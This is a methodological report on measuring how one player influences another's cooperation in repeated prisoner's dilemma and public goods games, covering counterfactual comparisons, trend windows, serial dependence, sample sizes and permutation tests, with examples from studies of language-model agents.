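# Measuring whether one agent changes another's behaviour in repeated games

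## What it means for one agent to change another's behaviour

In a repeated game, the same players play many times and see each other's past moves, so one player can change how the other plays. The players may be people, software agents that learn by trial and error, or language models. To measure this influence, a researcher has to compare what a player did with what the same player would have done against a partner who behaved differently. Researchers can't observe what the player would have done, which is the main reason influence is hard to measure.

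In this report, the source is the agent whose influence is in question, and the target is the agent whose behaviour the researcher tracks. A round is one play of the game, and a match is a whole sequence of rounds between the same players.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most work on this question uses the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the source's payoff first.

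| | Target cooperates | Target defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Source cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Source defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 per round, still less than 3. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call 5, 3, 1 and 0 the "conventional values", and Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, use them to test language models.

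Repetition matters because each player can offer or withhold cooperation in later rounds. If the players meet once, or for a number of rounds that both know in advance, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) explain in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot foresee how long the game will last.

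Researchers usually summarise a player's behaviour by its cooperation rate, the share of rounds in a stated window in which the player cooperates. The window can be a whole match, the last five rounds, or round 3 across a hundred matches, and researchers with the same data can report quite different rates if they pick different windows.

### Reacting, and changing the rule

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or its probability, for every possible history. Two players can have 262,144 different histories before the last round of a ten-round match, so researchers often restrict themselves to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the player using the strategy cooperated, after only the other player cooperated,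 and after both defected.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known example. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so its probabilities, in the order just given, are (1, 0, 1, 0). Suspicious tit-for-tat has the same four probabilities but opens with a defection. A player who always cooperates has (1, 1, 1, 1), and one who always defects has (0, 0, 0, 0).

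A reaction is a different move under an unchanged strategy. For example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round of a ten-round match against a partner who always cooperates. If it then starts afresh against a partner who always defects, it cooperates only in the first round, so its cooperation rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The player follows the same rule in both matches, but someone who saw only the two rates could mistake its reaction for a change in strategy.

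A learner can also change its strategy, the rule that links the previous round's outcome to its next move. Press and Dyson describe an "evolutionary player", who adjusts the four probabilities in small steps, each in a direction that raises the player's own score. After enough steps, the same outcome in the previous round leads to a different next move.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) give a formal version of this distinction in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In their running example, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm's automated system decides whether to hire. If somebody forces the worker to attend and the hiring system has no information about it, the system keeps applying its existing rule. If a lottery settles who attends, and this is known before anyone picks a rule, the hiring rule may be different. They call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions,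 respectively, where a "policy" is a strategy. The fit with repeated games is imperfect because their agents pick a rule in advance, knowing about the intervention, whereas a learner usually finds out what the source is like by playing against it and changes its rule along the way.

Whether a target's strategy has changed depends on the kind of rule the researcher uses to describe it. A learning program assigns a next move to every history, so strictly speaking it is a single fixed strategy, and everything it does is a reaction. A workable convention is to describe the target by its four memory-one probabilities and to say its strategy has changed when those probabilities change. Under this convention, a language model with frozen weights can change strategy during a match, because its response to the same last round may differ as the record of play grows.

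Scores are a poor guide to whether one agent has changed another's behaviour. Jung and colleagues point out that very different strategies can produce identical scores. Press and Dyson prove the stronger result that, against a player who remembers only the last round, any opponent with a longer memory produces the same scores as some opponent that also remembers only the last round.

### Influence as a comparison

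Both reaction and strategy change can be effects of the source. To claim that they are, one needs to know what the target would have done otherwise. Influence is the difference between what the target does and what it would have done had the source behaved in a stated other way:

E[Y | source plays A] − E[Y | source plays B]

Y is the target's cooperation, either 1 or 0 for a single round or a rate over a window of rounds. E is the average over many matches, which is needed because either player may choose moves partly at random. A and B are two ways for the source to behave. Each can be a fixed list of moves or a strategy, such as tit-for-tat, in which the source's moves depend on the target's.

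The form of the definition comes from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the unit's response under that treatment minus its response under another. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a repeated game, the unit is one target in one match. The source plays either A or B in that match, so we can observe the target's response to only one of them.

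One way to try to get around this is to have the target play twice, first against B and then against A. Holland explains that this requires the response not to depend on when the treatment comes, and the first treatment not to affect the second measurement. A person who has just faced ten rounds of defection is unlikely to start the next match unaffected. A program that the researcher resets to its starting state comes much closer to meeting these conditions, although two runs can still differ by chance if it picks its moves at random.

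The other approach is to compare averages across targets rather than outcomes for a single target, with some targets meeting A and others meeting B. This works if the assignment is unrelated to how cooperative the targets already were, which is why researchers assign them at random. For the same reason, "source plays A" in the formula has to mean that the researcher made the source play A. A source that chooses its own behaviour may well cooperate mostly with targets that were already cooperative, and the formula would then give a large difference even if the source had no influence.

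### The answer depends on the alternative

The influence of a source A on a target can only be measured relative to a specified alternative source B, and the result depends on the choice of B. When the tit-for-tat target plays ten rounds against an A that always cooperates, its cooperation rate is 1.0. If B always defects, the target's rate under B is 0.1 and the influence is 0.9. If B tosses a fair coin each round, the expected rate is 0.55 and the influence is 0.45. If B also plays tit-for-tat, both players cooperate throughout and the influence is zero.

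The same requirement applies to causal questions generally. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* uses the example of weight loss, which exercise, depression and amputation can all cause. The effect of "weight loss" on anything is therefore not well defined, and "a cooperative source" is about as vague a description.

Jung and colleagues specify both sides of their comparison. They had language models play 30-round matches against two generous and two extortionate programmed opponents, with 50 matches for each opponent. They then subtracted the cooperation rate against the extortionate pair from the rate against the generous pair. A difference near zero means that the model hardly distinguished between the pairs, whether because it cooperated with everybody or defected against everybody. Because the measure compares the two pairs only with each other, it cannot show whether the generous opponents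 raised cooperation or the extortionate ones lowered it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much outside games. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between language-model agents, compares against runs in which the first agent had no instruction to influence the second unduly. It separates the effect of giving that instruction from the shift associated with an actual attempt at influence. The two figures can differ because an agent may not act on the instruction. The experimenters assigned only the instruction, not whether the agent attempted influence.

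### Whether, which way, how much, and for how long

A measure of influence may answer four separate questions, and many measures answer only one or two of them.

An average influence of zero does not show that the source has no influence. If A makes half of the targets cooperate 20 percentage points more than B does, and the other half 20 points less, the formula gives zero even though the source affected every target.

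The sign of the difference gives the direction of the change, but some measures discard it. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards a learning agent according to how far its action shifts the probabilities of another agent's next action, compared with the other actions it could have taken. This quantity is never negative, so a push towards defection can score as highly as a push towards cooperation. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, though in their experiments the reward went together with more cooperation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also discards the sign, by taking the absolute difference between a language model's average cooperation rates under two versions of a prompt. The cause there is the wording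 of the prompt rather than the other player, but the subtraction is the same.

The target's behaviour under B limits how large a change A can produce. A target that cooperates in 95% of rounds under B can increase its cooperation by at most 5 percentage points under A, however susceptible it is. The measured size of the change also depends on which rounds are counted. An effect confined to the last two of ten rounds looks small in a rate taken over the whole match.

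Testing whether the influence lasts requires measuring the target's behaviour after the source has left. The natural design is to have the source play A with some targets and B with others, then replace it in every match with the same programmed partner and compare the targets' cooperation afterwards. A tit-for-tat target copies the source's final move once, and if the replacement ignores what the target does, the target's later moves don't depend on the source. A target whose strategy has changed may keep behaving differently for many rounds. Lasting influence is therefore some evidence that the strategy changed, though an unchanged strategy with a long memory can also produce it.

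### Influence without intent

The formula does not depend on what the source wanted. Press and Dyson, for example, construct memory-one strategies that fix the source's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a chosen multiple of the target's gain. For a multiple of three, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the source alone cooperated, 7/26 after the target alone cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Against this strategy, a target that always defects averages 1 per round in the long run. A target that always cooperates averages about 1.91, while the source averages about 3.73. So a target that adjusts its play to raise its own score has reason to cooperate more, even though the source gains three times as much.

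The source only has to keep applying those four probabilities, and can leave the strategy "mindlessly in place", as Press and Dyson put it, while the target adjusts. In the ten numerical runs they plot, with a multiple of five, the target always ended where the source's score was highest. They had no general proof of this, and the target was a simple score-climber, not a person. Still, the example shows that one agent can influence another without intending to. Whoever picks an extortionate strategy may have a purpose, but the same four probabilities would steer the same target if a programming error had produced them.

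A source can also intend to change a target's behaviour without changing it, as when it tries to teach the target to cooperate and fails completely. Hammond and colleagues list intent and social influence as separate notions that researchers have defined with causal models. Evidence of intent has to come from something other than the target's cooperation rate, such as what the source would have done if the target had been unable to respond.

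### Two targets with the same record

Two hypothetical targets each play a ten-round match with a source that always cooperates. The first, the counter, defects until the source has cooperated four times, then cooperates for the rest of the match. The second, the clock, defects in the first four rounds and cooperates from the fifth, whatever the source does. It may have needed four rounds to understand the game. In the table, C means cooperation and D means defection.

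| Target | Source always cooperates | Source always defects | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | DDDDCCCCCC (0.6) | DDDDDDDDDD (0) | 0.6 |
| Clock | DDDDCCCCCC (0.6) | DDDDCCCCCC (0.6) | 0 |

A researcher who has only the matches with the cooperative source sees identical records for the two targets. Each target's cooperation rate rises from 0.2 in the first five rounds to 1.0 in the last five, so the trend measure (late rate minus early rate) is 0.8 for both. The targets differ only in the column the researcher did not observe. The source's influence on the counter also lasts. If a constant defector replaces the cooperative source after round 10, the counter keeps cooperating because its condition is already met.

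Behaviour that depends little on the partner also occurs in practice. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner and play with partners who keep changing. People cooperated in 56.1% of cases with fixed partners and in 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the open-source language models in the study did not follow this pattern, and several had a strong default tendency to cooperate in both settings. The comparison varies how players are matched, not what a particular partner does, so those models may still respond to a partner's behaviour. But because a model may cooperate by default, a high cooperation rate against a friendly partner is weak evidence that the partner influenced it.

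## Tracking an opponent's cooperation across rounds

The trend measure gave 0.8 for both the counter and the clock, although the source had influenced only the counter. It is appealing because it needs only a record of the target's moves.

To calculate it, a researcher writes down the target's move in each round, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, chooses an early and a late window, and subtracts the early cooperation rate from the late one. For a match of n rounds and two windows of w rounds each, the trend measure T is

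T = [y(n−w+1) + … + y(n)] / w − [y(1) + … + y(w)] / w

where y(t) is the target's move in round t. T lies between −1 and +1, and a positive value means that the target cooperated more at the end than at the start.

Suppose that a target plays this 40-round match:

| Rounds | Target's moves | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | CCDDDDCDDC | 0.4 |
| 11–20 | DCDCCDCCDC | 0.6 |
| 21–30 | CDCCCDCCDC | 0.7 |
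| 31–40 | CCCCCCCDDD | 0.7 |

The target cooperates in 4 of the first 10 rounds and 7 of the last 10, so T, calculated with ten-round windows, is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. A difference of three cooperative moves could also be due to chance.

### Variants of the measure

T ignores the 20 rounds between the two windows. Fitting a straight line through all 40 moves brings them in. The slope of the line is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(y(t) − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

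where t̄ is the average round number, 20.5, and ȳ is the cooperation rate over the whole match, 0.6. In the example the slope is about 0.0075 per round, which adds up to 0.29 between rounds 1 and 40. That is close to T, but a straight line describes this target badly, since most of its rise comes by round 20 and it defects in the last three rounds.

Another option is a running rate, which averages all rounds so far. It responds slowly because early rounds never drop out. In the example, it rises only from 0.4 after round 10 to 0.6 after round 40. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, plot this rate for three language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They found that the running rate of one model, Phi4, often declined, but they base their conclusions on average rates under different tournament rules. Phi4 cooperated in 43% of rounds when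 agents played both teammates and members of a rival team, compared with 21% when there were no teams and 13% when agents played only rivals. Qwen3 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Cogito did not follow the pattern.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tracks cooperation over 100 rounds with a ten-round rolling average, which replaces the oldest round with the newest at each step. With a fixed partner, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated far more than people did for most of the match but ended near the human rate. Phi came close to the human rate only in rounds 10 to 20. The study concludes that a model can briefly match people's cooperation rate without changing over time as they do.

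With many matches, a researcher can plot the average for each round. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did this for a public goods game, in which players contribute points to a common pool that grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. They averaged 100 games of 20 rounds for each setting, and compared models told they were playing "another AI agent" with models told they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to favour the collective, GPT-4o gave 2.25 fewer points out of 10 if told it was playing itself. When both had selfish instructions, it gave 2.98 more. They conclude that the label significantly changes cooperation, although in a second study with reworded prompts and no reminders of the rules, the differences shrank to 0.47 fewer and 0.15 more. Comparing curves between conditions cancels out any decline common to both. Subtracting early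 from late rounds would have picked up such declines, and Llama 4's contributions often fell sharply near the end whatever its instructions.

Some researchers use only the cooperation rate over a whole match. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play three 50-round matches against opponents described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The opponent was always a language model. The description affected how much people cooperated, but a whole-match rate cannot show when in the match the difference arose.

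The windows can be placed around a marked event, such as the source's first defection. Both players move at once, so the target can't respond to the defection until the next round, which is where the later window should start. If the source in the example first defects in round 21, the target's rate is 0.6 in rounds 11–20 and 0.7 in rounds 22–31, a change of +0.1. It is better for the experimenter to impose the event, because a source that chooses when to defect may be responding to the target.

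In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each player chose a quantity, and a larger quantity hurt the other player. The experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the language model responded with 5.0. In round 7 they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the model chose 3.75. They interpret these moves as retaliation followed by forgiveness. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of retaliation would change a cooperation rate measured over ten rounds by only 0.1, so short windows are better for measuring immediate reactions and long ones for lasting changes.

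The round of first defection can be measured without dividing the match into windows. Jung and colleagues record it in ten-round matches, entering 11 if the agent never defects. They found that reminding a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) of its total score delayed its first defection. But they warn that language models often defect early at random or switch back and forth, whereas people tend to cooperate steadily and then stop. In the 40-round example, the target first defects in round 3, and the measure would still be 3 if it had defected in every later round.

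The value entered for targets that never defect also affects the average. If half of the targets defect in round 1 and the other half never do, Jung and colleagues' rule gives an average of 6 in a ten-round match and 21 in a 40-round match. Leaving such cases out can also distort the average. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) measures how long simulated agents take to go back to a partner that betrayed them in rounds 81 to 120. The average covers only the runs in which the agent went back, which were 16 to 20 of the 20 runs for each type of agent. A type that often stayed away for good can therefore look quick to forgive.

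### How the windows change the answer

In the 40-round example, T can be anything from 0 to +0.4 depending on the windows:

| Windows | Late rate − early rate | T |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 and last 5 rounds | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0 |
| First 10 and last 10 rounds | 0.7 − 0.4 | +0.3 |
| First 20 and last 20 rounds | 0.7 − 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 10 rounds each, leaving out round 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 | +0.4 |
| 10 rounds each, leaving out round 40 | 0.8 − 0.4 | +0.4 |

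Short windows give more weight to how the target opens and finishes, and in a five-round window, one move changes the cooperation rate by 0.2. Longer windows give more stable rates but include rounds in which the target is still changing. The data don't determine the right length, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the moves can largely determine the result.

An opponent's cooperation can change sharply in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tracked 25 models over ten-round games and compared their cooperation in the final round with their average over rounds 1 to 8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9, and dropped to 0% in round 10. An average over late rounds that stopped at round 9 would miss the drop, and an average of rounds 9 and 10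 would be at least 27%, a rate the model showed in neither round.

Round 1 differs from later rounds because the target moves before it has seen the source do anything. Tonini and Galke therefore report opening moves separately and hide the new opponent's identity in that round. When Phi4 met only members of the rival team, it cooperated in 29% of openings but in 13% of all rounds. Including round 1 in the early window makes a decline like this look larger, or a rise look smaller. Opening moves in their tournaments are still subject to some influence, because the agents bring a plan from earlier matches.

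Openings and later moves can also respond differently to the same change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and measured how widely each model's cooperation varied across these factors, separately for the opening and for rounds 2 to 10. The ratio of the two ranges was 0.47 for Qwen3 235B-A22B and 3.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the payoffs affected openings more than later play in one model and less in the other. The round-by-round curves had similar shapes at the three payoff levels the study plots, so T would differ little between them. Yet the share of agents that never cooperated fell from 21.3% at the smallest payoffs to 8.9% at the largest.

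### Ceilings, floors and averages

T cannot exceed 1 minus the early cooperation rate, which is 0.6 in the example. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, so its T is zero whichever windows are used.

High rates like this are common among language models. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 10 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was at least 95% at every memory length. In the other 18, it fell as memory grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues compared rates between memory lengths, not between early and late rounds, and concluded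 that longer memory often undermines cooperation.

One possible correction is to divide a rise in cooperation by the largest rise possible. The +0.3 in the example becomes 0.3/0.6, or half of the possible gain. This correction is unreliable when cooperation is already near its maximum. A target that goes from 9 cooperative moves in 10 to 10 in 10 gets the maximum score of 1 because of a single move.

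A floor also limits how far cooperation can fall across rounds. In Affonso's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so it had almost no room to fall, and its trend was flatter than those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Opus fell from 99–100% in round 1 to 56.9% in round 10, a change of about −0.43. Yet Affonso classes Opus as a model that keeps cooperating to the end, Gemini 3 Pro as one that cooperates until defection can no longer bring punishment, and GPT-5 Nano as an unconditional defector.

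Averaging T over targets can hide opposite changes, just as averaging influence can. It can also create a pattern that no target shows. If ten targets each switch once from constant defection to constant cooperation, the first in round 4, the next in round 8, and so on up to round 40, the averaged curve climbs steadily, although no target changes gradually.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of two models that contributed nearly equal amounts on average but behaved differently. Seven copies of the same model played a 15-round public goods game in which they could also pay to reward or punish each other. OpenAI's o1-preview contributed an average of 9.24 tokens out of 20, and o3-mini on its low reasoning setting contributed 9.28. But 44% of o1-preview's agents were high contributors (15 tokens or more) and 51% were free riders (5 or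 fewer), compared with 0% and 7% of o3-mini's agents.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use contributions over time to distinguish models that sustain cooperation, fluctuate, gradually cooperate less or stick to a fixed strategy. They conclude that reasoning models are often worse at cooperating than traditional ones. A fluctuating model can have the same T as a fixed one if both windows fall in the same phase of its fluctuation.

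### Influence that begins in round 2

Even with carefully chosen windows, the early window doesn't record how the target behaves without the source's influence. The target sees the source's first move before round 2, so the source may already have influenced the target in nine of the window's ten rounds.

Against a source that always cooperates for 40 rounds, suspicious tit-for-tat defects in round 1 and then cooperates 39 times, so T is 1.0 − 0.9 = +0.1. It would never cooperate against a source that always defects, so the source's influence on the target's cooperation rate, measured against that alternative, is 39/40, or 0.975. For ordinary tit-for-tat, the influence is also 0.975, but T is zero. Using round 1 alone as the early window would raise T to 1.0 for suspicious tit-for-tat but leave it at zero for the ordinary version.

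A baseline from outside the match avoids this difficulty. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often language models spent resources to check their teammates' work in a series of survival games. The baseline was a copy of the same model that kept no memory between games. With a scripted teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 for its memoryless copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7, compared with 6.2 for its copy, not a significant difference. Chen concludes that the more capable models learn to trust a reliable partner and that the smaller ones do so weakly or not at all.

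The memoryless copy also can't learn the game, so comparing against it could confuse the effects of trust and practice. Chen responds that checking depended on the teammate's record. When the teammate made one mistake, in the first game, Opus made 2.1 checks per game in the reliable games that followed, compared with 1.3 when the teammate never failed. A before-and-after comparison could not have found this effect, because there were no games before the mistake.

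### Preventing a decline

A source can also have a large influence by keeping the target's behaviour the same. If a target's cooperation rate would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.2 but the source keeps it at 0.7, T is zero even though the source's influence on the late cooperation rate is 0.5.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, found nearly this pattern in ten-round public goods games with ten players. In their baseline, the share of their wealth that language models contributed fell by 0.031 per round. Replacing one of the ten players with a program that always contributed everything slowed the decline to 0.002 per round. With two such programs, the share rose by 0.012 per round.

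The baseline slope amounts to a fall of about 0.28 from round 1 to round 10, compared with about 0.02 for the slope with one program. Hu and colleagues conclude that the programs stopped cooperation from collapsing, though they attribute this to the models adapting strategically rather than adopting a cooperative norm. They could detect a single program's influence only because they had also run groups without one, since contributions barely changed in the groups that included it.

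## Telling a change from chance

In the 40-round example, the target cooperated 4 times in the first ten rounds and 7 times in the last ten. Even if its probability of cooperating were the same in every round, its cooperation rate would vary from one window to the next.

The standard error measures how much a rate would vary if the researcher could collect the same data again. For data that are all 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(ȳ(1−ȳ)/n), where ȳ is the rate and n the number of independent observations. For the difference between two windows of ten rounds, the squared errors add up:

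√(0.4 × 0.6/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) = √0.045 ≈ 0.21

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about −0.12 to +0.72. This interval is rough with so few rounds, so many researchers would use Fisher's exact test instead. Given that 11 of the 20 moves were cooperative, the test calculates the probability that a random split into two groups of ten would be at least as uneven as 4 and 7. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.37, so the match gives little reason to think that anything changed.

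### Why rounds are not independent

Both calculations assume that rounds are independent. But a tit-for-tat target copies any run of defections by the source, and a person who has decided to punish may defect several times in a row. The target's move in one round then helps predict its next move, a pattern called serial dependence or autocorrelation. Let ρ be the correlation between the target's moves in consecutive rounds. If a target cooperates half the time and repeats its previous move in three rounds out of four, ρ is 0.5.

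When ρ is positive, each new round partly repeats what the last one showed. The variance of an average is then larger than usual by a factor of 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at every distance, a result that *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives for long series. If the correlation between rounds k apart is ρ to the power k, the factor works out at (1+ρ)/(1−ρ), and n rounds are worth only

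n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.5, the data are worth a third of their count, so each ten-round window counts for about 3.3 rounds and the standard error of T rises from 0.21 to 0.37. Short windows suffer slightly less, because they contain few pairs of rounds that are far apart. With the finite-series formula in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), the factor for ten rounds is 2.6 rather than 3, and the standard error is 0.34.

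The match in the example shows almost no dependence of this kind. The target cooperated in 14 of the 24 rounds that followed its own cooperation and in 9 of the 15 that followed its own defection, which gives an estimated ρ of about −0.02. But an estimate from 39 pairs of rounds has a standard error of about 0.16, so the true value could easily be 0.25. One short match is not enough to measure ρ well enough to correct for it reliably.

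### Counting matches instead of rounds

The usual solution is to treat the match as the unit of analysis. The researcher calculates one number per match, such as T, and divides its standard deviation across matches by the square root of the number of matches to get the standard error. Serial dependence needs no correction because the variation in T already reflects it. A more basic reason to analyse matches is that rounds played by one target, however many, are evidence only about that target, so a claim about how a source affects targets in general needs more than one target.

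Miller treats the same problem in language-model tests, where several questions may concern one passage of text. He recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of questions. If the answers in a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one in one reading test and 1.10 times in another. In repeated games, the match corresponds to the passage. If each target plays several matches, the errors should be clustered by target, because a person carries experience from one match to the next.

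*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 ten-round games, or 400 decisions, for each setting of its prisoner's dilemma experiment. A cooperation rate of 0.5 from such data would have a standard error of 0.025 if all 400 decisions were independent. The standard error would be 0.079 if each game were all cooperation or all defection. If decisions within a game are positively correlated, the standard error lies between these two values.

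How many matches does a comparison between two sources need? Researchers commonly ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For separate groups of equal size, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

matches per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measure across matches and δ is the difference to detect. Take σ² = 0.135, which is the 0.045 from the example multiplied by 3 to allow for ρ = 0.5. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in T then takes about 210 matches in each condition, and detecting 5 points takes about 850. Both numbers are optimistic, since 0.135 covers only the randomness within a match and leaves out real differences between targets.

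It helps if the same target can meet both sources, which a program can do if the researcher resets it in between. If the two values of T have a correlation of 0.5 across targets, about 106 targets are enough, each playing twice.

Many experiments with language models are much smaller. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran 30 ten-round matches per condition and correctly treated each match as one observation. The variance of a match's cooperation rate can't exceed 0.25, so 30 matches per condition are enough to detect a difference of about 36 percentage points even in the worst case. Their largest effect, 76 points, is far above that. They also found that changing how the prompt presents past rounds mostly moved cooperation by less than 10 points. This finding is less secure, because 30 matches per condition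 would reliably detect a 10-point shift only if the standard deviation across matches were below about 0.14.

### Regression to the mean

More matches don't help if the researcher has selected the targets by their early behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 targets each cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round, whatever the source does. A researcher who wants to know whether a source can reform uncooperative targets picks those that cooperated at most twice in the first ten rounds. About 55 targets qualify, with an average early rate of 0.18. In the last ten rounds they cooperate about half of the time, so their average T is about +0.32. The standard error is only 0.02, so the result looks like very strong evidence that the source reformed them.

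This is regression to the mean. The selected targets had an unlucky start, and luck doesn't carry over. If the researcher had instead picked targets that cooperated at least eight times, those targets would have appeared to get worse by the same amount.

Differences between real targets weaken the effect but don't remove it. If half of the targets cooperate 30% of the time and the other half 70%, nearly all of those selected come from the 30% group, and their cooperation still appears to rise by about 15 percentage points.

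The same thing can happen within a single match. A source that starts to punish when the target's recent cooperation is unusually low will often see it recover, whether or not the punishment worked. One remedy is to use separate rounds for selection and for the baseline. In the example with 1,000 targets, a researcher who selects on rounds 1–10 but measures the early rate in rounds 11–20 finds an average change of zero. Another remedy is to compare the selected targets with targets that were selected the same way but met a different source.

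### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the standard-error formula with the data themselves. It can use any measure, including one whose distribution nobody has worked out. Here is how it would apply to the association between two players' moves:

1. Calculate the measure from the real data, for example the share of rounds in which the target's move matches the source's previous move.
2. Rearrange the data in a way that would make no systematic difference if the null hypothesis (the claim under test, usually that there is no effect) were true, and calculate the measure again.
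3. Repeat this N times, and count the number b of rearrangements that give a value at least as large as the real one.
4. The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where the added ones stand for the real data, as Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain.

The second step decides what the test is about.

| What the researcher rearranges | Null hypothesis |
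|---|---|
| Single rounds within one player's moves | Every ordering of that player's moves is equally likely, whatever the other player did |
| Which source's moves go with which target's | Each target's sequence of moves is independent of its own source's, and the matches are otherwise alike |
| The timing of one player's moves | The two sequences are independent, and the shifted one is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time |
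| The labels A and B across matches | No target's result depends on which source it met |

Shuffling single rounds is the easiest method, and also works for T. If the target in the example had made its 24 cooperative moves and 16 defections in a random order, T would be at least 0.3 in one direction or the other 26% of the time. (Fisher's test gave 37% because it leaves out the middle 20 rounds.) But shuffling destroys serial dependence, so the shuffled series have fewer long runs than the real one. They therefore produce large values of T less often, which makes an ordinary result look exceptional.

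Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, simulated pairs of unconnected populations. A test that shuffled time points found a significant correlation in 30% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of population, whereas a valid test would do so in at most 5%. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that more data need not solve this problem. The permutation test is exact if the observations are independent and identically distributed, but its error rate can be far from the intended level when the hypothesis being tested is only that the autocorrelation is zero. A small p-value may therefore reflect only dependence between rounds, which the researcher probably already knew about.

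Shuffling the source's moves is still valid if the experimenter's program chose them by tossing a coin each round, because every ordering was then equally likely. This holds however strongly the target's own moves depend on one another.

Re-pairing whole matches avoids the problem for any kind of source. The researcher combines the source's moves from match 1 with the target's moves from another match, for example match 7, and does the same throughout the data. Both series keep their internal order. If all players cooperate less as a match goes on, that decline also appears in the re-paired matches, so it isn't mistaken for influence. The method needs several matches, since three allow only six pairings and the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. Yuan and Shou suggest around 20 or more independent trials without systematic differences. Mixing matches with different instructions would break that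 condition, because the source and target in each real match would share instructions.

With only one long match, the researcher can test for independence by shifting one series in time. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou independently proved that a version of this test is valid. The researcher cuts r rounds from each end of one series and slides the other series past it by up to r rounds in either direction. B is the number of positions, including the original, that give an association at least as strong as the original. The test rejects independence at the 5% level if B/(r + 1) is at most 0.05.

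Harris tried the shift test on simulated series of 300 steps with two possible states, which look much like a record of cooperation and defection. Each series had a 10% chance per step of jumping to a random state. Fisher's exact test usually rejected independence even when the two series were unrelated. The shift test wrongly rejected it in 10 of 1,000 simulations, and detected a real connection in 869 of 1,000.

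Most matches are too short for it. Even when the original position gives the strongest association, B is 1, so r must be at least 19. In a 40-round match, that leaves two rounds to compare.

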